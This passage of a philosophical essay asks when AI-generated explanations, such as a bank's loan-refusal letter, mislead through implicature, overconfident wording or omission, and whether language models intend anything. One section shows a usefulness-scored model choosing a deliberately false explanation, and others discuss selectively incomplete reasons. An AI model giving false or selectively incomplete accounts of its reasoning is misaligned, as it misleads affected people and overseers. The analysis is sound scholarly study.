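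Researchers therefore have to specify whether a test scores what an explanation literally says or its implication that the stated reasons are complete. To score the literal content, they check whether each stated reason had the influence claimed for it. To score the implication, they look for unmentioned factors that had at least as much influence as the stated ones. This distinction partly settles the dispute over hint tests, because a model's failure to mention the hint that decided its answer is misleading only if the explanation reads as a full account.

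Scoring explanations by their content opens a loophole. A developer could train a model to add "among other things" to every explanation, and no omission would count against it. The explanations would be accurate but nearly useless. In Grice's terms, a vague explanation breaks the maxim of quantity (give enough information) rather than the maxim of quality (be truthful). Researchers can address this by reporting, separately from accuracy, how much of the influence on an answer its explanation covers.

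Researchers should also report the question they asked. Had Alan asked Barb what she was doing that day, instead of whether she was going to the party, "I have to work" would not have suggested that she wasn't going. Similarly, readers can fairly take a model's explanation as complete if the model was asked to list everything that affected its answer, but not if it was asked for one consideration in favour of that answer.

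### Wording more confident than the evidence

An explanation can also mislead through its tone. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not assert what they lack evidence for, so a flat "because" suggests that the writer has good grounds, and "clearly because" suggests very good ones. On this basis, Bakhshi (2026) argues in *Saying More Than They Know* that a claim's rhetorical weight should be proportional to its evidence. The paper's examples include a sentence saying that some studies suggest sleep deprivation may impair a type of memory, and another saying that "without question" it impairs attention and destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. The second would mislead readers about how settled the science is, even if they already accepted that sleep loss is bad for memory.

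Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models. The paper's main score for each text is

δ = ρ × εₚ / (ε₉ + 1).

Here ρ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, such as groups of three parallel phrases. εₚ is the number of expressions per sentence that sound hesitant without tying the claim to evidence, and ε₉ counts genuine markers of evidence or uncertainty, such as "may". The average was 0.017 for the language models, 0.012 for the non-experts and 0.009 for the experts. The models used the expressions counted by εₚ about twice as often as either group of people, and groups of three nearly twice as often as the experts.

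These figures show a difference in style, but they are poor evidence that the models were overconfident, because the score does not compare claims with the evidence for them. Since the formula multiplies by εₚ, a text made entirely of "without question" sentences would score zero if it contained no hesitant phrases. A language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi did not establish its reliability against human annotators. The prompts also told the language models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have produced some of the hesitant phrases.

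A stated reason can be checked more directly than those essays. Suppose a model writes "clearly because" in 100 explanations, and researchers find by changing the inputs that the named factor influenced the answer in only 60 of them. "Clearly" is then too strong, and "probably" would be about right. Researchers must still decide how much confidence each word conveys to readers, but they don't need to count rhetorical devices.

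### Whether anyone has to mean it

If a language model generated Lucie's letter and nobody at the bank read it, perhaps nobody meant her to think that her credit history was the only reason. Whether the letter still implicates this depends on the theory of implicature.

Under Grice's definition, as Saul sets it out, someone who says that *p* conversationally implicates that *q* only if (1) the audience presumes that the speaker is cooperating, (2) the audience has to suppose that the speaker thinks that *q* to maintain that presumption, and (3) the speaker thinks the audience can work this out. Grice also required implicatures to be calculable, meaning that a hearer could in principle work them out by the kind of reasoning Lucie used. Lucie can go through the six steps whatever produced the letter, so that requirement is met. But the third condition is not met if there was no speaker with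 any thoughts on the matter.

Saul argues that a speaker can meet these conditions without meaning what she implicates. Suppose a professor writes a long reference for Roland, a terrible philosopher whom she likes. She lists his classes and topics without praising him. She knows the hiring committee could see what this implies, but hopes they will read in a hurry and be impressed by the detail. Her letter meets the conditions for implicating that Roland is no good, although she wants the committee to believe the opposite. The professor still knows what her readers could work out, but when a machine writes the letter, there may be no one who knows this.

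Another of Saul's letter examples is closer to that situation. A professor believes that Felix, an excellent philosopher, is applying for a typing job, so she praises only his typing and punctuality. The letter goes to a philosophy department, which concludes that he is a poor philosopher. Saul calls this an audience-implicature, something the audience takes the speaker to have implicated, and holds that the audience is wrong in this case. If Lucie's letter belongs in this category, the mistake is hers.

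Davis holds that a speaker's intentions alone determine what they implicate. A woman who answers "I feel sick" with "A flying saucer is nearby" may therefore be implicating that there are doctors on board, if that is what she means. Saul objects that this gives speakers too much authority over what their words convey. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, also holds that an implicature must be intended, but counts one that the audience missed if the speaker had made the intention available. On both Davis's and Bianchi's views, a system without intentions implicates nothing. If no person adopts its letter as their own, the letter can't mislead by implicature, even if many applicants misread it.

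Kasmirli distinguishes what a speaker implicates, which the speaker must mean, from what an utterance implicates, which is whatever a typical audience would take the speaker to mean indirectly. In her example, Donald phones Rita to ask about her former student Omar, who has applied for a job at Donald's university. Rita thinks Omar is an excellent philosopher, but she is so eager to describe his kindness and charity work that she forgets to mention his philosophy. Donald takes the omission to mean that Omar is a poor philosopher and rejects him. Kasmirli holds that Rita's utterance did implicate this, and that Rita may be responsible for it because she didn't consider how Donald would understand her. Zvolenszky similarly argues that speakers often take on commitments they never intended to convey, and that slips of the tongue are only a special case of this.

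Rita's case resembles Lucie's letter more closely than the others do, because the damage comes from something left out by accident. But conclusions about Rita don't automatically apply to the letter, because Rita is a person who meant other things by what she said. Kasmirli's test is what a typical audience would take a speaker to intend, and readers who don't think of a text as having a speaker may not consider that. Her typical audience can also use what it knows about the particular speaker, so the same "because" might implicate that the explanation is complete in a letter from a bank but not in a technical log whose users know that the program always prints a single factor.

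Her notion of what an utterance implicates is the most workable of these for judging AI explanations. If the test required an intention, no omission could count as misleading until philosophers had settled whether language models intend anything. Counting every inference that any reader draws would make the letter misleading whenever someone carelessly misread it. With the typical reader as the standard, the bank can be at fault even if nobody there meant to mislead Lucie, because it could have asked a few applicants what they took the sentence to mean.

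## What the reader takes an explanation to mean

Suppose the bank asks a few applicants what they took its letter to mean. Anna replies that the bank refused her because her credit history is short. Boris understood his letter the same way, but thinks the bank is hiding its real reason. Carla adds that her nineteen-year-old son shouldn't apply either. The three believe and infer different things, but they all understood the sentence.

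### Uptake, belief and inference

The philosopher J. L. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, called this understanding uptake. It occurs when a hearer recognises both the meaning of an utterance and its force, which is what the speaker is doing in saying it, such as warning, promising or reporting. Someone who hears "The ice is thin" and takes it for small talk has understood the meaning but missed the warning.

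Boris's case shows that uptake does not require belief. Austin separated what a speaker does in saying something (an illocutionary act) from what the speaker brings about by saying it (a perlocutionary act). Reiland's *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* gives asserting as an example of the first and persuading as an example of the second. The bank asserted its reason to Boris without persuading him. Carla went beyond uptake, because her conclusion about her son depends on what she knows about him. Lucie took the letter to imply that nothing else stood in her way, which is part of how she understood it, and then went beyond uptake by inferring that she should wait a few years. A researcher who asks applicants only whether they plan to reapply will not be able to separate what they understood from what they believed or inferred.

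Readers can easily overlook the force of an AI system's explanation. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, describe an imagined traveller, David, who asks a chatbot why it recommended a destination. It replies that it prioritised family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. David understands the reply and is satisfied, but he can't tell whether his remarks affected the recommendation or whether the chatbot cited them afterwards to justify it. If he takes an argument for the destination as a report of how the chatbot chose it, he has mistaken the explanation's force.

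Austin held that performing an illocutionary act involves securing uptake, so a speaker hasn't warned anyone unless someone recognises the words as a warning. The philosopher Rae Langton used this to argue that an audience can silence speakers by failing to recognise what they are trying to do. In *Uptake in Action*, de Gaynesford defends a revised version of her analysis against objections he concedes are strong. One reason to doubt that warning requires uptake is that a council that puts up a "thin ice" sign seems to have warned all the skaters, including one who never looked at it. But the council did not communicate with that skater. Whether or not warning requires uptake, successful communication does, and clear wording makes uptake likely but doesn't guarantee it.

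Later writers disagree about what the hearer contributes. Those who follow Grice treat uptake as recognising the speaker's communicative intention. Marina Sbisà gives the hearer a larger role, holding that what an utterance counts as depends partly on what the participants accept it as. The bank can word its letter to make uptake possible, but it can find out whether uptake occurred only by asking the recipient.

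### Explaining as an act aimed at an audience

A reader can fully accept an explanation of an event and still not understand why it happened. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, quotes the example of a climate scientist who tells her young son that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet. He believes her and can repeat what she said, but he has no idea how the gases cause warming.

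According to Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, the philosopher Peter Achinstein held that people explain when they answer a question intending to make the matter understandable, by letting the audience know that the answer is correct. A correct answer need not produce understanding. On this view, the boy's explanation lacks whatever would let him see how the answer works.

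Achinstein also allowed explanations to be elliptical, that is, to leave out what a particular audience can supply. "Because your credit history is short" may explain a loan refusal to a loan officer, who knows how lenders use credit histories, but not to a first-time borrower.

Achinstein's definition requires an intention, which is hard to program. Sovrano and Vitali replaced it with answering questions that the user probably has but has not asked. They tested the idea on more than 60 people, using one system that approves credit and another that predicts heart disease. One explainer presented all its information at once, another answered "how" and "why" questions, and the last answered more kinds of question and let users type their own. Explainers that answered more questions were significantly more effective. This is some evidence that anticipating questions helps readers, although the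 last explainer added two features at once, so their effects can't be separated. The result is not evidence about Achinstein's definition, because the study replaced the intention that the definition requires.

### A model of the speaker and the listener

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) includes the listener in a mathematical model of explanation. It builds on the rational speech act framework, which turns Grice's ideas about conversation into calculations. The listener asks why something happened and considers several possible worlds, each consisting of a causal structure and the facts of the case. Before hearing a message m, the listener gives each world w a probability, Prior(w). The message "because X" is true in every world where X actually contributed to the outcome, even if something else would have produced it anyway.

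1. The literal listener takes the message at face value. He drops the worlds where it is false and keeps the others in their old proportions: P₀(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) if m is true in w, and 0 otherwise. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".)
2. The listener has a decision problem, which is a set of actions a and a reward R(a, w) for each action in each world. He tends to choose the action with the highest expected reward: π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β × Σ P₀(w | m) R(a, w)), where the sum is over worlds. The larger β is, the more reliably he chooses the best action.
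3. The speaker knows which world is actual and works out what the literal listener would gain from each message: U(m, w) = Σ π₀(a | m) R(a, w), summed over actions. She tends to choose the most useful message after subtracting the cost of producing and processing it: S(m | w) ∝ exp(β′ × (U(m, w) − Cost(m))), where β′ sets how reliably she does so.
4. The pragmatic listener considers why she chose that message: P₁(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × S(m | w). He then chooses an action as in step 2, using these new probabilities. Call the result π₁(a | m).

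The quality of an explanation is the difference it makes to the pragmatic listener's reward in the actual world:

Goodness(m, w) = Σ π₁(a | m) R(a, w) − Σ π(a) R(a, w),

where π(a) is the probability of choosing a without any explanation. The idea that speakers give partial information to guide a decision comes from earlier models, such as the one in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021). Harding and colleagues add the causal meaning of "because".

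Lucie's letter is a small example, again with invented numbers. The bank's form has room for only one reason. She considers three possibilities equally likely: her short history alone caused the refusal, her postcode alone caused it, or each was enough by itself. She can wait two years and apply again, or borrow now from a second lender that charges more but ignores both factors.

| What caused the refusal | Reward for waiting | Reward for using the second lender |
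|---|---|---|
| Short history alone | 10 | 4 |
| Postcode alone | 0 | 4 |
| Each enough by itself | 0 | 4 |

In this example, everyone always picks the best option and both reasons are equally easy to give. With no explanation, waiting is worth 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, so Lucie uses the second lender. If she takes "because your credit history is short" literally, she rules out only the middle row. Waiting is now worth 5, so she waits. If the letter gives her postcode as the reason instead, waiting is worth 0 and she uses the second lender.

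A cooperative speaker foresees this and names the credit history only if it was the sole cause, since otherwise Lucie would wait in vain. Lucie reasons pragmatically and knows how such a speaker chooses, so when she reads "because your credit history is short", she becomes certain that nothing else caused the refusal. In this way the model gets "only because" from "because" without assuming that Lucie already knows how people tend to read such letters.

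If the history was the sole cause, the sentence's goodness is 10 − 4 = 6. If each factor was enough by itself, the same sentence is still true, but its goodness is 0 − 4 = −4, and Lucie would have been better off if she had been given no reason. Harding and colleagues describe a similar case in which a pigeon pecks at anything red. "Because the target is scarlet" is true, but it leads the pragmatic listener to think the bird ignores other reds.

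People often ask "why?" when they have no decision to make. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in similar situations. Suppose a thatched house burns down in a drought, in a place where droughts are common (80% of summers) and thatched roofs are rare (10% of houses). If a fire requires both, replacing the roof makes a difference in 80% of cases and ending the drought in only 10%, so the speaker should mention the roof. If either is enough, the figures are 20% and 90%, so the speaker should mention the drought. This matches experiments in which people cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both causes and the usual one when either is enough. The match is evidence that the model describes how people choose explanations, but it doesn't establish that usefulness is what makes an explanation good.

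All these examples assume that the speaker knows the truth and wants only to help. Harding and colleagues say future work could drop these assumptions. If either is false, the pragmatic listener's inference from what an explanation leaves out fails, as Lucie's Gricean reasoning did.

### When a false explanation helps

The formula for goodness doesn't include whether the explanation is true. Truth matters only to the literal listener, and the speaker can exploit his trust. We can see this by adding a fourth possibility to Lucie's case, with a probability of 1%, and reducing the others to 33% each. In the fourth, her postcode alone caused the refusal, but the bank will stop using postcodes within two years, so waiting is worth 10.

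Suppose the fourth possibility is true and the bank knows it. If the letter truthfully names her postcode, Lucie uses the second lender and gets 4, the same as with no letter, so the letter's goodness is 0. If it falsely blames her credit history, she waits and gets 10, so its goodness is 6. The model's cooperative speaker writes the false letter. After reading it, Lucie is about 97% sure that her history was the sole cause, and she gives the remaining 3% to the possibility that the bank has told her something false for her own good.

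Kim had raised this problem for pragmatic theories in general, in which an explanation's quality depends on what it does for its audience. If the goal is for more cancer doctors to trust a system's diagnoses, he asks, why not give them a hypnotising explanation? Harding and colleagues' formula avoids some versions of this problem, because it counts the listener's reward and a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis gains nothing. But if the system is right more often than the doctors are, the hypnotising explanation improves their decisions and so scores well under the formula.

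A defender could say that a false letter isn't an explanation, because Harding and colleagues treat explanations as acts that convey causal information. That reply works, but only by adding a requirement of truth that the formula lacks. A defender could also reply that Lucie has other decisions to make. Suppose she would also gain 8 by complaining about the use of her postcode, and would complain only if the letter named it. The true letter now scores 8 and the false one still scores 6. But if complaining were worth only 5, the false letter would score higher again, and Lucie's claim to an honest answer shouldn't depend on the value of her complaint.

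Kim's solution is to make accuracy a separate condition. In his grasp-ability test, an explanation is good to the extent that the audience understands it, and understanding has three conditions:

- The audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
- The explanation is reasonably accurate.
- The audience doesn't get the answers right by luck.

His example is a black applicant whose mortgage an AI system has refused. The bank submits ten equally qualified fake applications, and the system accepts all five from white applicants and two of the five from black applicants. The system has linked African American names with poor postcodes. The explanation is good only if it lets the applicant say with confidence that a whiter-sounding name would have improved their chances. Lucie's false letter fails this test because it names a cause that had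 no influence and also leaves her believing that a different postcode wouldn't have helped.

Kim requires only reasonable accuracy because he wants to allow for simplification. He says a picture of humans descending from apes is strictly incorrect but may be the best way to explain evolution to a kindergartner. He leaves open how much inaccuracy is too much. Still, requiring a minimum level of accuracy is a better safeguard than including accuracy as a term in the formula, because a large enough benefit could outweigh that term. Usefulness can then be the basis for choosing between explanations that meet the minimum.

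Requiring only accuracy would allow another kind of deception. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who tells a rejected applicant that she would have been approved if she had earned more, held her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. This is accurate, but the lender deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Kim's first condition catches the omission, but only if somebody thinks to ask the applicant about her sex.

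### Whose understanding counts

Martens and colleagues argue that no single standard can define a good explanation, because recipients and their goals differ. A data scientist may want to find an error in the system, a rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change, and a regulator may want to check that the lender obeyed the law. Even when the purpose is clear, an explanation can work for one reader and fail for another.

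Mathur and Desai imagine Margaret, a 72-year-old who uses an app to manage her medication. The app advises her to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, it lists fatigue on five of the last seven days, an average blood pressure of 142/91 and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads this twice, doesn't understand it and never raises it with her doctor, who would have understood it immediately.

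The explanation failed if we judge it by its actual reader, but succeeded if we judge it by a competent one, meaning someone who knows what the figures mean. However, the writer can choose how much competence to assume, and a company could defend almost any explanation by assuming enough. The intended reader seems a better standard, because the app was supposed to inform Margaret. But a company can intend its explanations mainly for its lawyers, whoever receives them, and it is unclear whom a language model intends to address, if anyone.

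Kasmirli judges what an utterance implicates by reference to a typical audience. That standard can also work here, as long as the audience consists of people who receive such explanations and need them for the same purpose. For the app, these are elderly patients living at home, so the writer can't assume they have a medical degree.

The actual reader should count for more in a conversation than in a letter written for a type of reader, because a chatbot receives replies from a particular person. Another of Mathur and Desai's characters, a student called Kimi, gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation. The first explanation would have been adequate for an ordinary student, but by the third, Kimi's answers had shown that it wasn't working for her, and a human tutor would have tried something else.

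### The procedure actually applied, in intelligible form

European law requires some explanations to be both accurate and understandable. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, she received information indicating that her credit was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

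Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to such automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court noted that the word for "meaningful" has different senses in different language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Polish importance, while the English can also suggest intelligibility. The Court treated these senses as complementary and held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in "a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

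An explanation must meet both requirements. A complex formula might describe the procedure exactly, but the Court ruled that providing the formula alone is not enough. A clear account of a procedure that the company didn't use would fail because of the word "actually". The Court also considered the explanation's main purpose, which is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. That resembles Harding and colleagues' decision problem, except that here a false account fails even if it is useful.

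The relevant reader is the customer. The regulation requires companies to take "appropriate measures" to inform people in clear and plain language, particularly when addressing a child. This suggests that companies must write for the kind of person receiving the explanation, but need not guarantee that every such person will understand it.

Lucie's original letter would probably not meet the standard, because it leaves out her postcode. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. It adds that a company could appropriately tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A letter giving the effects of a longer history and a different postcode would do this.

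Readers who understand an explanation usually still can't check whether it is true. The Austrian court's expert therefore proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to the customer, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose other people's data, and the formula might be a trade secret. If a company raises these objections, the Court requires it to give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

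## Whether language models intend anything by their explanations

European law entitles Lucie to an account of the procedure that the bank actually applied. If a language model wrote her letter, some philosophers would say that she hasn't received an account of anything, because the letter is meaningless. Their argument has two premises:

1. An utterance has meaning only if whoever or whatever produced it had a communicative intention.
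2. Language models have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that everything language models generate is meaningless, which would include their explanations. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that systems trained only on text cannot form intentions to refer to things in the world. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, quote a later statement by Bender and others that generated text is not grounded in communicative intent, and they too doubt that it is.

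Philosophers dispute whether meaning requires intentions, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests that intentions may be only one route to it. Even if meaning doesn't require intentions, it still matters whether language models have them, because Davis and Bianchi tie implicature to intention, and a system can lie to someone only if it has some goal about what that person will believe.

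### What a model would need

To have a communicative intention in Grice's sense, a language model would need a representation of its reader and a goal about what the reader believes. It would also need to be stable enough for its explanation to have a single meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes communicative intentions as relatively determinate, stable over time and rationally integrated with an agent's other intentions and beliefs.

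Researchers could test whether the bank's model gives a stable reason by having it explain the same refusal 100 times. If all 100 explanations name Lucie's short credit history in different words, only the wording varies. If 55 name her credit history and 45 name her income, the model had not settled on a reason. The reason should also stay the same when Lucie rewords her question or asks a follow-up, unless she mentions something that ought to change it. A stable reason isn't enough to show intention, though, since a printed form also gives the same reason every time without intending anything.

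Intending something doesn't require conscious deliberation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept implicit intentions, as when Sita sees what she takes to be a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She doesn't stop to choose between the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but she means the animal because her thought about it led to her words. The claim that language models lack even this kind of intention is a claim about how they work, so evidence could overturn it.

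A weaker standard for intention would make the second premise false. *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024) follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in treating intentions as the reasons that speakers may give when asked. A language model meets this standard because it gives a reason whenever a user asks for one. We can't use the standard here because we are trying to determine whether those reasons are accurate.

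### The case against intention

Before a language model processes text, other software splits it into tokens and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it refers to the animal or the equipment, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that nothing in the model settles which one its output is about. They are right about the input, but each layer of the network then updates its representation of a token using the surrounding text, so the later representations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

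They add that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and that it operates only on numbers in every case. But nerve cells also pass on similar signals whether the source is the eye or the ear. Whether a language model intends anything depends on what its internal states correspond to and what they do. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) cites a study by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so these states function in some ways like beliefs.

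Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that if a language model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token, because that is what developers train it to do. They confuse how developers arrived at the network's weights with what the network does once it has them. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but people intend many things besides having children.

Sampling is a more serious problem. The software chooses each token partly at random, to a degree that engineers set with a parameter called temperature. Sita can also choose between several wordings, but they all express the same thought. A language model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this as evidence that no thought lies behind any of them. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so this variation disappears, but nobody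 would conclude that the model had acquired an intention. The argument needs measurements of how often the content changes, as in the test with 100 explanations, and not only the fact that it can change.

### Evidence about the reader, the goal and stability

Some evidence suggests that language models represent what a user wants. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six models, and it could tell whether someone sharing something, such as a finished project, wanted recognition or an evaluation. By default, three of the models did not act on this information and responded to the surface of the message instead. Williams and Bayne, however, judge from other studies that models' ability to reason about people's mental states is brittle at best.

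There is weaker evidence that models have goals about what the reader believes. Williams and Bayne point to "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as translating a text into Spanish or finding the antonym of a word. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by altering the state, so the state guides action somewhat as an intention does. But a model can have the task of finding an antonym without having any goal about what the reader will believe.

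In one small case, a model's position stayed largely stable under follow-up questions. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked Claude Sonnet in November 2025 whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It recommended regulation over a ban, partly because such companions can give genuine comfort. When Muhammad asked it to reconsider in terms such as "commodification of intimacy", it kept its conclusion. He then asked it to assume that long-term studies had found the companions bad for mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict and said that a ban would be more defensible if the harms were severe, but it did not withdraw its claim about comfort.

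Muhammad concludes that the model described a change of position without making one. That seems harsh, since a person told about unnamed studies might also give a conditional answer. The exchange is weak evidence that the model's position was stable, because it remained recognisable through two challenges. It does not show what would have happened if he had started again with the same question.

### Which thing would have the intention

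"The model" could refer to the trained network, the process that runs in one conversation, or the character the text portrays. Any intention behind an explanation might also belong to the developer or to a company using the system.

The trained network is unlikely to be what intends an explanation. Its weights are fixed before Lucie applies, so they can't contain an intention about her, although they may dispose the system to form one. The same weights are also used in many conversations at once and may produce contradictory explanations in two of them.

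A single conversation avoids this problem but seems to lack memory. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the tokens persist from one step of generation to the next, and that the network has to reconstruct everything else from them. But the network reconstructs its earlier states exactly, so a plan formed while it processed Lucie's question is available again at every later word, and an intention could last throughout the answer.

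Resampling is still a problem for this candidate. Two answers to the same question start from identical states. If one answer names Lucie's credit history and the other her income, the content wasn't settled until the software drew a token at random. An intention is supposed to explain the choice of word, and one that appears only after the draw can't do that. The network might then continue with the reason it had started to give, much as a person defends an arbitrary choice.

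The philosopher Fintan Mallory suggests that users engage in make-believe, treating a chatbot as a character who can talk. Magnus and colleagues compare this to using Orion's belt to point out a star, which doesn't require anyone to believe in Orion. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. There is evidence that the character also affects the system's processing. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After training, reactions suited to the assistant, such as empathy, appeared in the model's internal states while it was still processing the user's message. This might be the system's own intention, or the system might be working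 out what such a character would intend, as a novelist does for a villain.

Attributing the intention to a person or company is more straightforward, but it covers fewer cases. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request is his. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody plays the father's part in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. No one at OpenAI had a view on Amanda Guinzburg's essays. Williams and Bayne allow that their reply is weaker when an organisation endorses a system's output in advance, as a police department might with automated fines. Lucie's bank does this. It intends its letters to inform applicants, and we can hold it to what they state. But if nobody there knows why the system refused her, the bank has only a general intention to tell her the reason, whatever it is, and the specific reason given,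 "credit history", still came from the model.

### Assertion, proto-assertion and quasi-assertion

Philosophers usually discuss these issues in terms of assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. Williams and Bayne give three reasons for thinking that chatbots assert:

- People use chatbots because their output is often informative, and developers train them to make it so.
- We distinguish a chatbot's statements from its questions, warnings and fiction, and complain about falsehoods only in the statements.
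- Chatbots can defend a statement, explain it and retract it when a user challenges it.

However, many accounts of assertion require a speaker who understands the words, has beliefs and intentions, can reason about the audience's mind and is subject to the norms of assertion. Butlin and Viebahn interpret this last condition to mean that others can sanction the speaker. A person who loses credibility is worse off, but they think a chatbot loses nothing, like a thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints.

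Magnus and colleagues doubt that a system can acquire beliefs about itself by repeating first-person language from its training text. A chatbot doesn't need such beliefs to generate "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but "I chose this essay because of its voice" is a claim about the speaker. Even if chatbots can assert facts about Spain, it doesn't follow that they can sincerely report their own reasons.

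Williams and Bayne hold that chatbots make proto-assertions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did that day has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only partly. They think a chatbot also falls between asserting and not asserting, though with a different mix of abilities. Green and Michel deny that anything can be a speech act to a degree. Williams and Bayne's view seems more plausible for children, since it is hard to believe a child starts asserting at one particular moment.

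Their view implies that the second premise is too simple, but it doesn't refute the sceptical argument. If meaning requires an intention that selects one content, a partial intention might not be enough. The toddler's "zoo!" leaves it unclear whether she went there, wants to go there or is remembering a picture, and an adult has to work out which. Readers may be doing similar work when they interpret a chatbot, but its fluent sentences make it hard to tell how much.

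Another response is to stop calling chatbots' outputs "assertions". Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, considers the fallback position that chatbots make quasi-assertions, which pass on information as assertions do but without beliefs or intentions. Its defenders can point out that travellers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether a person or a computer makes it. If so, denying that chatbots have intentions changes only what we call their outputs.

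Almotahari rejects this position because he thinks people normally pass on knowledge through cooperation. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of the other person's conversational goal and act accordingly. Within a joint activity, we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us, or we would be free riders. We don't owe it to present-day language models, so they can't have it for us, and their speech isn't cooperative. A quasi-assertion therefore either needs cooperation, which models can't provide, or passes on knowledge differently from human speech.

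Cooperation does matter to Lucie, because she assumed the bank was trying to inform her when she inferred that the letter was complete. It is less clear that she needs respect. Almotahari argues that speakers who follow the cooperative principle by accident would be unreliable, but a system that developers have trained to follow it doesn't do so by accident. If it omitted important reasons in only one letter in 1,000, Lucie could reasonably treat its letters as complete, whether or not she owed it anything. The reciprocity argument may show that models lack a moral relationship with us, but a reader's inferences depend on how reliably the system gives relevant and sufficient information.

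### What models know about assertion

Nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though it may well be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it. The oddness disappears if she is only reading the words aloud. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) uses this paradox to test what language models know about assertion.

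Zheng and colleagues made up sentences about 200 everyday facts, such as whether a side gate is closed, and attributed them to a fictional speaker, Robin. They asked 12 models whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. The researchers then had Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add that she didn't believe it. The table gives the average change in acceptance, in percentage points, compared with when she asserted the same sentence.

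| Sentence | With reasoning before the answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with its first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

The models therefore responded to what Robin was doing as well as to her words. To find out how, Zheng and colleagues used the rational speech act framework, in which listeners reason about speakers' choices. They asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in, given what she said.

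The two sets of answers often conflicted. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. As speakers, most models ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" and had her say that it isn't safe. As listeners, many of the same models accepted that she could be in this situation when she said the sentence they had ruled out. Each model ran with and without reasoning, and its answers as listener and speaker fully agreed in only 4 of the 24 combinations. Reasoning made the mismatch worse. In two of the families, models mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

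This is weak evidence for the second premise, because the models were judging Robin's sentences, and someone can describe the norms of assertion inconsistently while following them. It does suggest that a model's fluent account of what speakers must believe is no evidence that the model meets that requirement. A more direct test would alter an internal state that tracks whether a statement is true, as Marks and Tegmark did, and check whether the model stops asserting that statement to a user who wants the truth.

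### Reporting an internal state

An explanation such as "I chose this because..." would be more credible if language models could report their own internal states. Gurnee and colleagues looked for states that a model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that made the model more likely, on average across 1,000 texts, to produce that token immediately or later. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

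In one experiment, researchers told a language model to think of a sport and then name it. The internal direction for the word "soccer" was active just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also divided the model's internal representation of each concept into a part made up of these word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

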